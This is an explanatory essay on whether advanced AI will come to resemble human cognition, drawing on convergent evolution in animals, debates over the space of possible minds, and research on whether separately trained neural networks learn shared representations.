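# Convergent evolution and divergence in intelligent systems: whether advanced AI will resemble human cognition

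## What it means for two minds to converge

Sharks and dolphins both have smooth, torpedo-shaped bodies with a fin on the back and a strong tail. They evolved this shape independently, which biologists call convergent evolution. Sharks descend from ancient fish, and dolphins from four-legged mammals that lived on land. Both developed the same shape because they hunt fish in water, where most other shapes take more energy to move. Ichthyosaurs, marine reptiles that died out about 94 million years ago, evolved it too.

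AI systems now hold conversations, write software and prove theorems, though the process that produced them has little in common with the one that produced brains. If all capable thinkers face a common set of constraints, advanced AI could end up working much as human cognition does. Otherwise, an AI could match people at every task and still work in ways no human would recognise. It is hard to tell from today's systems, because they already resemble people in many respects and much of that resemblance could have arisen without convergence.

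### Convergence and what it depends on

*Lessons from Convergent Evolution for AI Alignment* (Kulveit and Hadshar, 2023) applies the biological idea of convergence to AI. In the paper's sense, systems converge when they have different origins but develop similar features because they face similar pressures. For sharks and dolphins, the selection pressure comes from the laws of hydrodynamics and the need to swim fast without wasting energy. Their rough body shape is the attractor state, the outcome toward which the pressure leads. The basin of convergence is the range of starting points from which the pressure leads to that outcome, and a lineage enters this particular basin by taking up a certain way of hunting fish. Systems converge only in some features. Hydrodynamics has no bearing on what type of immune cells a dolphin has, for example, so anyone who claims that two systems have converged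 should specify which features they mean.

The usual opposite of convergence is contingency, the dependence of an outcome on particular starting points or accidents. *Convergent minds*, by Powell, Mikhalevich and Clayton, recounts the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould's argument that a replay of the "tape of life" would give radically different results. Gould was thinking mainly of animal body plans, so extending his claim to minds requires a further argument.

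Kulveit and Hadshar treat the two ideas as compatible. They argue that every case of convergence, traced back far enough, depends on something earlier. The shark shape needs a backbone, which evolved only once. Squid hunt in the same seas but have no backbone, and they look nothing like sharks.

A follow-up essay, *Contingency*, uses trees as an example. Trees evolved independently many times, which looks like very strong convergence, but all of them are vascular plants, which have internal tissue for conducting water and nutrients. Vascular plants appeared only once, some 420 to 430 million years ago, and without them there might never have been a tree. We therefore need to ask what a feature is contingent on, not just whether it is contingent. The answer also depends on how the feature is defined. If only plants with growth rings count as trees, then trees depend on the earlier appearance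 of seed plants. If any tall organism that lives on sunlight counts, they depend only on land plants. The definition of "human-like" is at least as flexible. A mind that is human-like in the loose sense of tracking objects and predicting events may depend on very little, while one that holds grudges may depend on a good deal of primate history.

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, a later essay in the same line of thought, gives an example from AI. Image classifiers, programs that label photographs, learn to call an apple an apple, just as people do. Yet a barely noticeable change to the pixels can make the program label the same picture "toaster" with high confidence. In an experiment the essay describes, Fort and colleagues trained classifiers on each image at several resolutions at once and required the label to stay the same across all of them. The new classifiers were much harder to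 fool, and the changes that did fool them made sense to people. For example, the attack turned a cloud into a mountain by drawing a dark contour and reusing the white as snow. A human-like concept of a mountain therefore seems to emerge from photographs, but only in a network designed to connect information from different scales. It is an open question how many other human concepts depend on a design detail like this.

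A feature can also be common without being convergent. When animals share a feature because they inherited it from a common ancestor, biologists call this homology. Kulveit and Hadshar give the example of hooves, which many animals have by descent, so their prevalence shows only that hooves do no great harm. To be evidence of convergence, a feature must have arisen separately several times.

The distinction is sound, but hooves are a poor example of homology. Gheerbrant, Filippo and Schmitt (2016), in *Convergence of Afrotherian and Laurasiatherian Ungulate-Like Mammals*, start from genetic evidence that the living "ungulates", the hoofed mammals of older classifications, belong to two separate branches of the mammals. Hooves also evolved in a dinosaur. Sereno, Saitta and colleagues (2026), in *Duck-billed dinosaur fleshy midline and hooves reveal terrestrial clay-template "mummification"*,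 describe two fossils of *Edmontosaurus* with hooves capping the toes of the hind feet, and Cyprus Mail's *Wyoming dinosaur mummies reveal a surprise* (2025) reported that the animal evolved them millions of years before any mammal did. The forelimb is a safer example of homology, because a human arm, a bat's wing and a whale's flipper contain the same bones in the same order. Sharks and dolphins show both homology and convergence, since they inherited their backbones from a common ancestor but evolved their similar outlines separately. If people can misclassify a trait as familiar as hooves, with fossils and genomes to check against, they can misclassify a trait of an AI system.

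Kulveit and Hadshar imagine alien scientists who have digital models of Earth's animals and some evolutionary history, but know nothing of Earth's physics. By studying cases of convergence, the aliens could probably work out a fair amount about water. People who study AI are in a similar position, since they can observe some minds but don't know the laws that govern them. A feature that recurs across biology, culture and technology probably depends on few specific conditions, so advanced AI is more likely to develop it too. Their candidates for such features include specialisation among parts, which appears in multicellular organisms (multicellularity probably arose independently at least 11 times) and in human economies.

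Kulveit and Hadshar acknowledge that biology is very unlike AI, but reply that evolution explored ways of processing information as well as body shapes. This makes the inference from biology to AI reasonable but uncertain, because it holds only if AI systems lie inside the basin of attraction, and the edges of a basin are hard to find. Kulveit and Hadshar also observe that most animals pursue goals only loosely and by habit, perhaps because tighter coherence takes more information processing than it is worth. They therefore suggest that consistent goal-seeking may be a weaker attractor than is assumed in many AI risk arguments.

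### Networks, models and the word "alignment"

Most current AI systems are neural networks. Solé and Seoane (2022), in *Evolution of Brains and Computers*, set out the simplest version, which Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts devised in the mid-twentieth century. An artificial neuron adds up the signals it receives, each multiplied by a weight, and fires if the total exceeds a threshold:

$$S_i(t+1)=\sigma\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{N}\omega_{ij}\,S_j(t)-\theta_i\Big)$$

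Here $S_j$ is 1 if neuron $j$ is firing and 0 if it is not, $\omega_{ij}$ is the weight of the connection from $j$ to $i$, and $\theta_i$ is the threshold of neuron $i$. The function $\sigma$ gives 1 when its argument is positive and 0 otherwise. Modern networks use smoother functions and may have many billions of weights. Training starts with random weights and repeatedly adjusts them in whatever direction reduces the network's error on a set of examples.

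A base model is a network trained only to predict text, most of it written by people. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant or a reasoning system. Preference training is a form of post-training that rewards the replies human or AI judges prefer. Alignment means that an AI system reliably pursues what people, on reflection, want it to pursue.

Neuroscientists often use "alignment" in a different sense. Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) titled a paper *Alignment between Brains and AI*, and a later version, *Convergent Evolution across Modalities, Scales and Training Trajectories*, promises evidence for "Human Brain–AI Alignment". The later version compares the internal activity of 630 AI models with brain scans of four people looking at photographs. This measures representational similarity, meaning how far two systems place the same inputs in the same relations to one another.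 A network could score very high on this measure and its owner could still use it for any purpose.

### Four levels of resemblance

An AI system may resemble a person in its behaviour, meaning what it does in response to a given input. It may also encode that input in similar patterns of internal activity, called representations, or turn the input into an output through a similar sequence of internal steps, called its mechanism. It may also have a similar motivation, meaning that its behaviour is aimed at similar things.

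A child and a pocket calculator both add 17 and 25 and get 42, so their behaviour is identical for this sum, but they represent the numbers differently. Many calculators store each digit as four on-or-off signals, with 7 as 0111 and 8 as 1000. Those codes differ in every position, whereas a child who has learned to count thinks of 7 and 8 as next to each other.

Sharing a representation would not guarantee a shared mechanism either. Two children may both picture numbers along a line, but one adds 5 to 7 by counting on her fingers while the other remembers that the answer is 12. Minds that share a mechanism can also differ in motivation. Two children can carry the 1 in the same way, one because she likes sums and the other because he may not go out to play until he has finished. The difference will show when no one is watching them. A calculator also carries the 1, but it has no motivation.

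Even the similarity in behaviour holds only for the sums someone has tried. On a page of long multiplications, the child will get tired and start making mistakes, while the calculator will be right every time until a number is too long for its display.

Researchers mostly have to study human thinking from the outside. *Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Cognition Beyond Behavioral Imitation?* (2026) argues that human thinking is implicit and that only its products, such as actions, can be observed. AI systems are easier to study in one respect, because a researcher can record the activity of every unit. *Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators* (2025) accordingly treats what a model's internal workings reveal about cognition as a separate question from whether its output looks human. But even a complete recording has to be interpreted, and comparing it with human thinking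 requires equally detailed human data.

### Five explanations of a likeness

An apparent similarity between an AI system and people at one of these levels could have arisen in five ways, and several may apply at once.

A likeness between two minds may be the result of independent convergence. If so, it should appear repeatedly, from different starting points, in systems that had no human data and whose designers did not imitate a brain. It should also weaken when researchers change the pressure thought to produce it. The case for convergence is much stronger if there is a mathematical reason to expect the likeness. Solé and Seoane cite work by Stephens and colleagues on the statistics of natural images, which found that edge detectors, like those in the retina and in the early layers of image networks, pick out the simplest and most salient features. That would be a reason for both an eye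 and a camera program to start by detecting edges.

A model may also have inherited its likeness to people from human-written training data. In that case, changing the data should change the likeness. Shared arbitrary details are another good sign of inheritance. Biologists take the shared genetic code as a mark of common descent because nobody would expect a replay of evolution to produce the same code. By the same reasoning, a model that favours 7 when asked for a random digit has almost certainly picked up the habit from people, whereas a model that can count may have converged with them on something useful.

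Engineers have also copied brains on purpose. McCulloch and Pitts based their formal neuron on what physiologists then knew of nerve cells. *Cajal's legacy in the digital era* recounts that the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which most accounts treat as the start of modern AI research, took human intelligence as its reference. Solé and Seoane attribute the likeness between brains and networks to both imitation and convergence, and the two are entangled in vision. Engineers gave image networks a hierarchy of layers modeled on the visual system, but training then shaped individual units to respond like particular nerve cells, which no engineer had specified. Testing a network before any training helps to separate imitation from convergence, since a likeness already present at that stage cannot have come from learning. Replacing the brain-inspired part with something else also helps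 to separate them.

Selection by people could also make AI resemble humans, since developers and users keep the versions they find familiar or pleasant. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, compare AI development to the domestication of animals, in which breeders choose for traits such as docility. If such selection produced the likeness, the likeness should increase when developers turn a base model into an assistant, and increase most in the traits that judges reward. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) has the opposite finding in its title. Where that holds, selection during post-training can't be the source of the likeness, and training on human data becomes the more likely explanation.

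Finally, the apparent likeness may come from the test or the observer rather than the system. *Beyond the Imitation Game* objects that evaluators often score AI by how well it replicates human behaviour, presuming without examination that human intelligence is the right standard for intelligence in general. People make the same error informally when they project human traits onto AI. Boudry and Friederich report that optimists about AI dismiss talk of power-hungry machines as anthropomorphism of this kind. If a likeness is an artefact, it should disappear when researchers switch to another measure or to unfamiliar inputs, or appear just as strongly when they shuffle the data at random.

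### Why language models are a poor test

Language models resemble people more than other AI systems do, but they are close to the worst place to look for independent convergence. Convergence requires separate origins, and a model trained on human text lacks a separate origin because the text was produced by the minds it is being compared with. If the model reasons or jokes like a person, we cannot tell whether the cause is inheritance or convergence, since both predict the similarity equally well.

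Comparing more language models adds little evidence of convergence. Ten models from ten companies learned from heavily overlapping text, and Boudry and Friederich note that AI developers share improvements so freely that the models' lines of descent become tangled. Agreement among the ten may therefore provide little more evidence than a single model would.

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* treats human text as another layer of shared environment, on top of physics and physical scale, so a person and a model that both learn from language can converge as two animals living in water do. That is a fair use of the word, but it narrows the range of minds that would converge. In the essay's thought experiment, aliens in the same physical universe should arrive at arithmetic, geometry and rough notions of objects and causes by themselves, but they are likely to form concepts of apples, money,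 smiles and promises only if they study Earth or train on human data. A language model that has the concept of a promise is therefore weak evidence that minds in general need one. Even its arithmetic is hard to interpret, since the text it learned from is full of arithmetic.

Better evidence has to come from more distant lineages, such as animals whose brains evolved separately, or networks that learned from images or from playing games against themselves. Even images carry some human influence, because a person usually chose where to point the camera. The decisive experiment would be to train a system as broadly capable as today's language models on nothing that people made, then check whether it resembles human minds. The broadly capable systems now in use were all trained first on human text.

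## What biological evolution shows about other minds

Some of the cleverest animals have brains very unlike ours. A crow has no layered cortex, and most of an octopus's neurons are in its arms. If these animals reason in some of the ways people do, then those ways of reasoning do not depend on one kind of brain, and it is more plausible that a machine could develop them too.

### Crows and apes

Western scrub jays, members of the crow family (corvids), hide food and retrieve it later. *The Mentality of Crows* (Emery and Clayton, 2004) reviews experiments in which the jays hid both perishable food and food that keeps. When the birds could return soon, they searched for the perishable food. After a long delay, they ignored it and searched for the food that keeps, so they must have remembered what they had hidden, where, and how long ago. In a later experiment, the jays hid crickets and peanuts,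 then learned that crickets rot faster than they had expected. They switched to the peanuts, although they normally prefer crickets.

Jays also steal from one another. In another experiment, jays hid food either alone or in front of another bird, and later recovered it in private. Jays that had stolen food before moved their own to new places, but only if another bird had watched them hide it. Jays with no experience of stealing left their food where it was. Emery and Clayton suggest that the thieves used their own experience of stealing to predict what the watcher would do.

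Other corvids show different skills. A New Caledonian crow named Betty bent a piece of wire into a hook and used it to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Some ravens, faced for the first time with meat hanging on a string, pulled the string up and held each loop with a foot until they could reach the meat. Rooks and jays given a series of choice tasks learn the general rule, as monkeys and apes do, while pigeons learn each task from scratch.

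Emery and Clayton sort these abilities into causal reasoning, flexibility, imagination and prospection (thinking about the future), and argue that apes have the same four. For example, chimpanzees carry stone tools for later use and can take over a partner's role in a cooperative task. The last common ancestor of birds and mammals lived around 320 million years ago, and nobody thinks it had these abilities.

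Bird and ape brains are very different. *Evolutionary Trajectories of Consciousness* reports that corvid and parrot brains weigh 1 to 25 grams, compared with about 400 for a chimpanzee's. Birds partly make up for this by packing their neurons much more densely. The neurons are also arranged in layers in the ape neocortex, the outer sheet of the brain, but in clusters in the corresponding region of bird brains, the pallium. Emery and Clayton therefore describe "divergent brain evolution with convergent mental evolution".

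That phrase slightly overstates the contrast, because the brains have some functional features in common. *Evolutionary Trajectories of Consciousness* lists four that evolved separately in birds and mammals: many neurons that combine information from different sources, a region that does the job of the mammalian prefrontal cortex, a rich supply of dopamine to these areas, and similar activity during working memory. If complex thought needs these four features, it constrains what a brain does more tightly than how the brain is laid out.

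A harder objection is that a bird could be brilliant at its speciality without having anything like general intelligence. *Crows Rival Monkeys in Cognitive Capacity* points out that researchers have often tested each species on its own speciality, such as tools for New Caledonian crows and hidden food for scrub jays. In 2016 Christian Rutz and colleagues reported that wild-caught New Caledonian crows also bend flexible twigs when they make tools, so Betty's hook may have owed more to the habits of her species than to insight.

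The kea, a New Zealand parrot, provides better evidence of general reasoning. *Kea show three signatures of domain-general statistical inference* describes experiments in which a person drew a hidden token from each of two jars, and the birds chose the hand more likely to hold a token worth food. They went by the proportion of good tokens in each jar rather than the number. They also allowed for a barrier that put some tokens out of the person's reach, and for a person's habit of picking the good ones. Nothing obvious in a kea's natural life would have prepared it for this. The paper suggests that this kind of inference may have evolved twice, but calls for tests on more birds and primates before drawing that conclusion.

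### Whether the circuits evolved twice

Crows and apes might still owe their abilities to circuits that both inherited. Mammals, birds and reptiles all process sights and sounds through a chain of three kinds of neuron. The first receives signals from the thalamus (a relay station deep in the brain), the second combines them, and the third sends the result out of the pallium. Biologists have argued for decades over whether their common ancestor already had this circuit.

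In *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues studied how the circuit forms in chicks, geckos and mice. To mark the neurons born at each of three stages, they injected chick embryos with a chemical that dividing cells take up into their DNA. They also recorded which genes were active in individual cells and where those cells were in the brain.

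The circuits form in different orders and from different tissue. In the main sensory region of the chick's pallium, the neurons that receive signals from the thalamus are born first, while in the mouse they are born after other neurons in the circuit. The mouse circuit grows from the upper part of the embryonic pallium and the chick's from the lower part. The team concluded that the circuits evolved separately and converged on the same function. In Stockholm University's *Birds and mammals build advanced brain circuits using different developmental mechanisms* (2025), team member Marco Grillo compares them to the wings of birds and bats.

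This conclusion assumes that circuits with a common origin must also develop in the same way. That is a reasonable rule of thumb, but over 320 million years a developmental schedule could change while the circuit it builds survives. The gecko also fits the conclusion poorly, because one of its circuits forms in the order seen in chicks but another forms in the order seen in mice, which could be a trace of an older pattern that all three animals inherited.

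Two other 2025 papers in *Science* compared the cells. Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues (2025), in *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds*, built atlases of cell types from chickens, mice and reptiles. *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium* used deep learning to compare enhancers, the stretches of DNA that control when a gene is active. Both papers, like Rueda-Alaña and colleagues, found that inhibitory neurons, which quieten other cells, are much the same in birds and mammals. The excitatory neurons, which carry the signal along the circuit, have mostly diverged. But all three studies found an excitatory group in the bird's mesopallium that resembles neurons in the deep layers of the mammalian cortex.

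Zaremba and colleagues also found convergence inside a single brain. Neurons in two separate regions of the chicken pallium, one near the top and one lower down, come to use similar genes late in development. Neurons can therefore end up alike without starting in the same place, so a likeness between an adult bird and an adult mammal does not prove that they inherited it. (The two teams share some members, so their results are not wholly independent.)

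Birds and mammals probably evolved their sensory circuits separately but built them from many of the same components. *Evolutionarily informed gene sets reveal conserved and lineage-modified transcriptional programs* describes the basic cell populations as deeply conserved across vertebrates whose forebrains look very different. The similarities between crows and apes, like those between sharks and dolphins, reflect both shared ancestry and convergent evolution.

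### Octopuses

The last common ancestor of octopuses and humans was probably a small worm-like animal that lived about 600 million years ago and had, at most, a very simple nervous system. Octopuses and their relatives evolved large brains independently of vertebrates. An octopus has about 500 million neurons, and most of them are in the arms, according to Peter Godfrey-Smith's *Other Minds* (2016). The central brain forms a ring around the gullet. An arm can make a reaching movement even after surgeons cut its connection to the brain.

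Octopuses find their way through mazes and learn to open jars. In 2009 Finn, Tregenza and Norman described octopuses in Indonesia that carry halves of coconut shells across the sea floor and later climb inside them for shelter. Carrying the shells is slow and awkward, and the benefit comes only later. Cuttlefish, which are close relatives, have a memory rather like that of the scrub jays. Jozet-Alves, Bertin and Clayton reported in 2013 that cuttlefish remember what they ate, where and how long ago, and use this to decide where to look for food.

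The evidence for octopuses is thinner than the evidence for corvids, but it helps show whether intelligence depends on social life. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* describes two leading theories of why primates became intelligent, which are that food was hard to find and that living with other primates was hard. Ravens and apes face both difficulties, so we can't learn which one mattered by comparing them. Most octopuses live alone, die within a year or two and never meet their parents. Social life therefore can't be necessary for tool use or flexible learning, though it may well be necessary for other abilities.

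*Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor* lists ape-like traits, including grief, play, envy and compassion, that evolved independently in elephants, whales and certain birds. The paper stresses how different these animals' brains are, but elephants and whales are mammals and have a neocortex, as apes do. The animals listed, which do not include octopuses, also tend to live for a long time among companions they know individually. The list gives some reason to think that human-like social feelings depend on human-like social lives, but much less reason to expect such feelings in every intelligent system.

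### Gould, Conway Morris and twelve flasks of bacteria

Stephen Jay Gould claimed in *Wonderful Life* (1989), his book on the fossils of the Burgess Shale in Canada, that a replay of life's history would turn out differently. These rocks preserve sea animals from about 508 million years ago, many with body plans unlike anything alive today. Gould saw no sign that the surviving lineages were better designed than those that died out. If survival was largely a matter of chance, a replay would have filled the world with other animals, probably none as intelligent as people.

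Simon Conway Morris, a palaeontologist whose own work on the Burgess Shale Gould had relied on, came to the opposite view. In *Life's Solution* (2003) he collected hundreds of cases of convergence. Octopuses and vertebrates both evolved eyes that work like a camera, for instance, and ants took up farming long before people did. He argued that life has an enormous number of conceivable forms but keeps returning to the same few, so only a few can work well. He thought that intelligence was among them, and that something like a human was close to inevitable once complex life had begun. (He also thought that life might begin very rarely.)

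Conway Morris's list is impressive, but it includes only things that evolved, and nobody can list the useful things that evolution could have produced and never did. *Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor* notes that human intelligence appeared late and only once, which makes it a poor fit for his argument. That single appearance gives little support to Gould's argument either, because any creature that wonders how likely intelligence is must live on a planet where it evolved, whatever the odds were.

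Biologists can replay evolution in bacteria, though they can't replay the history of animals. In 1988 Richard Lenski founded twelve populations of *E. coli* from a single strain and put them in identical flasks. Each day the researchers move one hundredth of each population into fresh liquid, where it grows back to its former size. That takes about 6.6 doublings, or generations ($\log_2 100\approx 6.6$), and the experiment has now run for more than 75,000 generations. The team regularly freezes samples, which it can revive to restart evolution from that point.

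The twelve populations evolved alike in many ways. They all came to grow faster than their ancestor on the sugar in the flasks, and they all evolved larger cells. They also all lost the ability to feed on another sugar, ribose, within the first 2,000 generations. Conway Morris could reasonably have expected these similarities.

The liquid also contains citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't feed on when oxygen is present. For more than 30,000 generations none of the twelve populations could use it. By generation 31,500 one could, and its numbers rose sharply. In *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008) tested whether this ability came from one extremely rare mutation or depended on earlier changes. They regrew frozen samples and found no citrate users among 8.4 trillion cells of the original ancestor, or among 9 trillion cells descended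 from samples of the first 15,000 generations. Samples from later generations produced citrate users significantly more often. Some change by about generation 20,000 had evidently made the ability easier to evolve, as Gould would have predicted.

Eight years later, Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich kept *E. coli* under conditions that favoured citrate users much more strongly. They obtained 46 separate citrate-using mutants, some in as few as 12 generations. An ability that had looked like a historical accident was almost routine under these conditions. How contingent an outcome is therefore depends on how strongly the environment selects for it, as well as on the population's history.

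The populations in the twelve flasks converged on some features, while others depended on each population's own history. The same could easily be true of minds. The experiment can't settle the argument about animals, though, because every population began with the same genes and lived in the same liquid.

### What every animal shares

All the animals in these comparisons think with neurons. The electrical pulses and many of the chemical signals that neurons use are older than the split between octopuses and vertebrates, so intelligence in both groups evolved from some of the same components. Each animal also has a single body that it must feed and that a predator can kill. It must learn what it needs in one lifetime, and all of its ancestors reproduced.

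These conditions explain much of the convergence. A jay keeps track of how long ago it hid a cricket because crickets rot and other jays steal. A program that proves theorems has no food to store or protect, so it may not converge on that kind of memory. Animals and machines may still share more abstract problems, such as acting on incomplete information or predicting what will happen next. The kea's ability to judge proportions is therefore a better candidate for a general feature of minds than its appetite.

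*Kea show three signatures of domain-general statistical inference* concludes that general reasoning does not require a layered cortex, so the builders of AI may not need to imitate one. *The Singular Intelligence Hypothesis*, an essay by a theoretical computer scientist, makes a much broader claim. It argues that primates, birds and octopuses would be unlikely to have ended up so alike if there were many ways to be intelligent, and proposes that any system with enough computing power will develop the same kind of intelligence. The essay concedes that ChatGPT is weak evidence for this because it learned from human text. The animal evidence is also weaker than it looks, because these animals all have neurons and bodies and live on the same planet.

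### The space of possible minds

A well-known argument in AI safety starts with all the minds that could exist rather than the few that do. In *The Universe of Minds*, Yampolskiy (2014) traces the idea of a space of possible minds to a 1984 paper by Aaron Sloman. Yampolskiy treats every mind as a piece of software and concludes that there are infinitely many.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about the dangers of advanced AI, gave the best-known version of the idea that human minds are a tiny fraction of possible minds in *The Design Space of Minds-in-General* (2008). He describes a map on which all humans fit into one tiny dot. Around the dot is a larger region of minds smarter than ours that we would still recognise as people, and beyond that is a far larger one that includes AIs unlike anything familiar. He argues that humans are so alike because we reproduce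 sexually. A complicated organ or instinct depends on many genes working together, and it would break down in the next generation unless nearly everyone carried the same ones. He says AI designs don't face this constraint, so two of them could differ more than a person differs from a petunia.

Yudkowsky notes that a trillion bits can specify up to $2^{10^{12}}$ different minds. A claim that all minds have some property therefore has that many chances to be false, and a claim that at least one mind has it has that many chances to be true. He therefore mainly advises against claiming that all minds do something or that none do.

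In *Humans in Funny Suits*, Yudkowsky explains why people find this advice hard to follow. Aliens in films tend to think like the people who wrote them, even when they are made of crystal. He traces this to how we understand one another. We can't work out another person's brain neuron by neuron, so we use our own as a model and ask what we would do in their place. This works because their brain is built like ours, but if we try it on a different kind of mind, we will be confident in an answer that is likely to be wrong. He gives natural selection as an example of something that designs complex machinery without emotions.

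*The Singular Intelligence Hypothesis* relies partly on the impression that crows and octopuses behave in understandable, relatable ways. Yudkowsky's second argument is more useful here because it gives a good reason to distrust that impression. The scrub jay experiments are stronger evidence because they compared birds that had stolen food with birds that had not, and the difference between them doesn't depend on whether people find jays relatable.

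The counting argument has a gap, which Quintin Pope, an AI alignment researcher, has pressed in detail. The number of minds that could exist does not tell us which ones we will get. Nearly every possible sequence of a million letters is gibberish, yet hardly any book in a library is, because people write books and do not draw them at random. Suppose $M$ is the set of possible minds, $H$ the human-like ones among them, and $p(m)$ the chance that a training process produces the mind $m$. The chance of getting a human-like mind is then

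$$P(H)=\sum_{m\in H}p(m),$$

which in general is not the fraction of $M$ that $H$ takes up. The two would be the same if training picked every mind with equal probability, but no training process does that. A commenter called stcredzero made a similar point in the discussion under MinibearRex (2012), *[SEQ RERUN] The Design Space of Minds in General*, by asking which AIs people could practically discover in the near future.

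Pope believes that the set of minds we can reach is small and fairly close to our own. He observes that human brains and the leading AI systems both learn mostly by prediction and less from reward, and that AI researchers arrived at this method because it worked, not by copying the brain. He adds that the training data comes largely from people. This may well make AI more human-like, but it can't show that minds converge independently, because the AI would be inheriting those traits from us.

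He also cites an experiment in which researchers trained an image classifier of nearly 30 million parameters by adjusting only 40 numbers. The researchers found the 40 directions to adjust by first training the network in the ordinary way and recording the path its parameters took. The result shows that training can follow a narrow path, but not that brains or very different networks would follow the same one.

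Yudkowsky's essay is more careful than some of the arguments people have based on it. He warns against generalising about all minds, and that warning applies equally to claims that AI is bound to be alien. To predict alien AI from the size of the space of possible minds, his side would have to show that the training methods people actually use favour minds unlike ours. They could do this by naming a human trait and showing that equally capable systems, trained in different ways, often lack it. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares offer parables and analogies instead of evidence. The complaint is fair on this point, although the three have a stake in the dispute because critics say their own work endangers the world.

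Pope's side has at least as much to prove. Similar data and a similar goal do not guarantee a similar mind. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, could learn to predict the same text as a language model, but it would do so by weighing every computable explanation of the text, which no person does. No one can build AIXI because it needs unlimited computing power, but it shows that the likeness has to come from something more specific than learning to predict. Pope would need to show that networks with different designs and different data, including data that people did not produce, develop the same human-like features, both internally and in their behaviour. He would also need to show that those features persist as the systems grow more capable and developers change how they train them. When a company switches from training a model to predict text to rewarding it for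 solving problems, it changes $p(m)$, and a likeness that researchers measured before the change may no longer be present.

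## Whether separately trained networks learn the same representations

Biologists have only a few intelligent lineages to compare, but AI researchers can train as many networks as they can afford, vary the design or the data, and record the activity inside each one. They can therefore check directly whether different networks learn to represent the world in the same way.

The best-known claim that separately trained networks learn the same representations comes from four researchers at MIT. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that as networks improve, they converge on a shared statistical model of reality, whatever their training data and objectives. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows that objects cast on a wall. On this view, photographs and sentences are both shadows of one world, and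 a network that becomes good enough at modelling either will learn much the same representation of that world.

If the hypothesis is right, the representations of separately trained networks converge in the strict sense, under a shared pressure to predict the world. The hypothesis does not cover mechanisms or motivation.

A representation here is a list of numbers, one for each neuron in a layer. Researchers can't compare two networks' lists number by number, because the twelfth neuron in one doesn't correspond to the twelfth in the other. They instead measure representational similarity, for example by checking whether both networks produce similar lists for dogs and wolves and very different lists for dogs and teapots.

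Huh and colleagues describe evidence for convergence that predates the hypothesis. In a 2015 experiment, Lenc and Vedaldi cut image networks in two and joined the front of one to the back of another through a simple adjustable layer. The joined network still worked well, even when one of the original networks had been trained on pictures of objects and the other on pictures of places. Early layers were easier to swap than later ones.

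The MIT team also compared 78 vision networks and found that those able to solve more tasks were more alike. Many of the 78 had learned from synthetic images, though, so some of the weaker networks may have differed because of their unusual training data rather than their weakness.

### Why networks might converge

Huh and colleagues suggest three pressures toward shared representations, one of which is the number of tasks. A network that only has to tell day from night can measure average brightness or look for the sun or street lamps. If it must also name animals and judge distances, far fewer representations will work for every task. Training on the whole internet amounts to setting an enormous number of tasks, so it should leave few representations that work for all of them.

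Greater capacity should also make networks more likely to learn the same representation. If there is a single best representation, small networks may be unable to express it and may each learn a different approximation. Larger networks are more likely to be able to express it.

But a network with billions of weights can also fit the same data in many needlessly complicated ways. The team argues that training favours simple solutions, and favours them more strongly in bigger networks, so large networks should end up near the simplest fit.

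These arguments are plausible, but they don't establish that the remaining set of solutions is small. The argument from capacity works only if one representation is best, and several very different ones might be equally good. What counts as simple also depends on a network's design, so a bias toward simplicity could lead networks with different designs to different solutions. The argument from many tasks applies only to general-purpose systems. The team accepts that a program for predicting protein structures and a program for keeping a car in its lane may have little in common.

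### An ideal world in which convergence follows

A mathematical version of the hypothesis holds in a simplified world made up of a sequence of separate events. Every event has exactly one appearance in each medium, such as one picture and one word, and no two events share an appearance. Mathematicians call such a matching bijective.

The learner is contrastive, meaning it predicts whether two observations come from nearby moments or from moments picked at random. It maps observations $a$ and $b$ to vectors $f(a)$ and $f(b)$ and bases its prediction on their inner product $\langle f(a),f(b)\rangle$, the sum of the products of matching entries.

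Suppose that a fraction $q$ of the pairs in training really are nearby. Let $P(a,b)$ be the probability that a nearby pair consists of $a$ and $b$, and $P(a)$ the probability of $a$ by itself. The pair $(a,b)$ then turns up as a nearby pair with probability $q\,P(a,b)$, and as a random pair with probability $(1-q)\,P(a)P(b)$. The best possible judgement is the logarithm of the ratio between these, so a perfect learner has

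$$\langle f(a),f(b)\rangle=\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}+c,\qquad c=\log\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

The first term is the pointwise mutual information of $a$ and $b$. It is positive when $a$ and $b$ occur together more often than they would by chance, and negative when they occur together less often. The constant $c$ is the same for every pair.

Suppose a farm contains only knives, forks and tractors, and an observer records 100 pairs of things that appear close together. Each row gives the first member of the pair and each column the second.

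| | Knife | Fork | Tractor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Knife** | 10 | 8 | 2 | 20 |
| **Fork** | 8 | 10 | 2 | 20 |
| **Tractor** | 2 | 2 | 56 | 60 |

For a knife and a fork the ratio is $0.08/(0.2\times0.2)=2$, and its natural logarithm is 0.69. For a knife and a tractor the ratio is $0.02/(0.2\times0.6)=1/6$, and its logarithm is −1.79. A learner working from photographs of the farm and another working from the words alone would both arrive at these logarithms, up to a constant, because the counts are the same in both media.

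If a writer calls both knives and forks "cutlery", no amount of that text will let a learner tell them apart, though a learner with photographs still can. If the writer rarely mentions tractors because they are always there, tractors will appear less often in the text than in the photographs, and the representations will differ. The convergence result therefore holds only for media that record the same events in the same proportions. It also requires ample data, perfect training, and a world smooth enough for inner products to express the right values. Strictly, it covers contrastive learners, whereas most large language models learn by predicting the next word.

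Huh and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They doubt that language can convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, or that a picture can convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". They suggest that when two media carry different information, the information they share limits how closely representations can agree.

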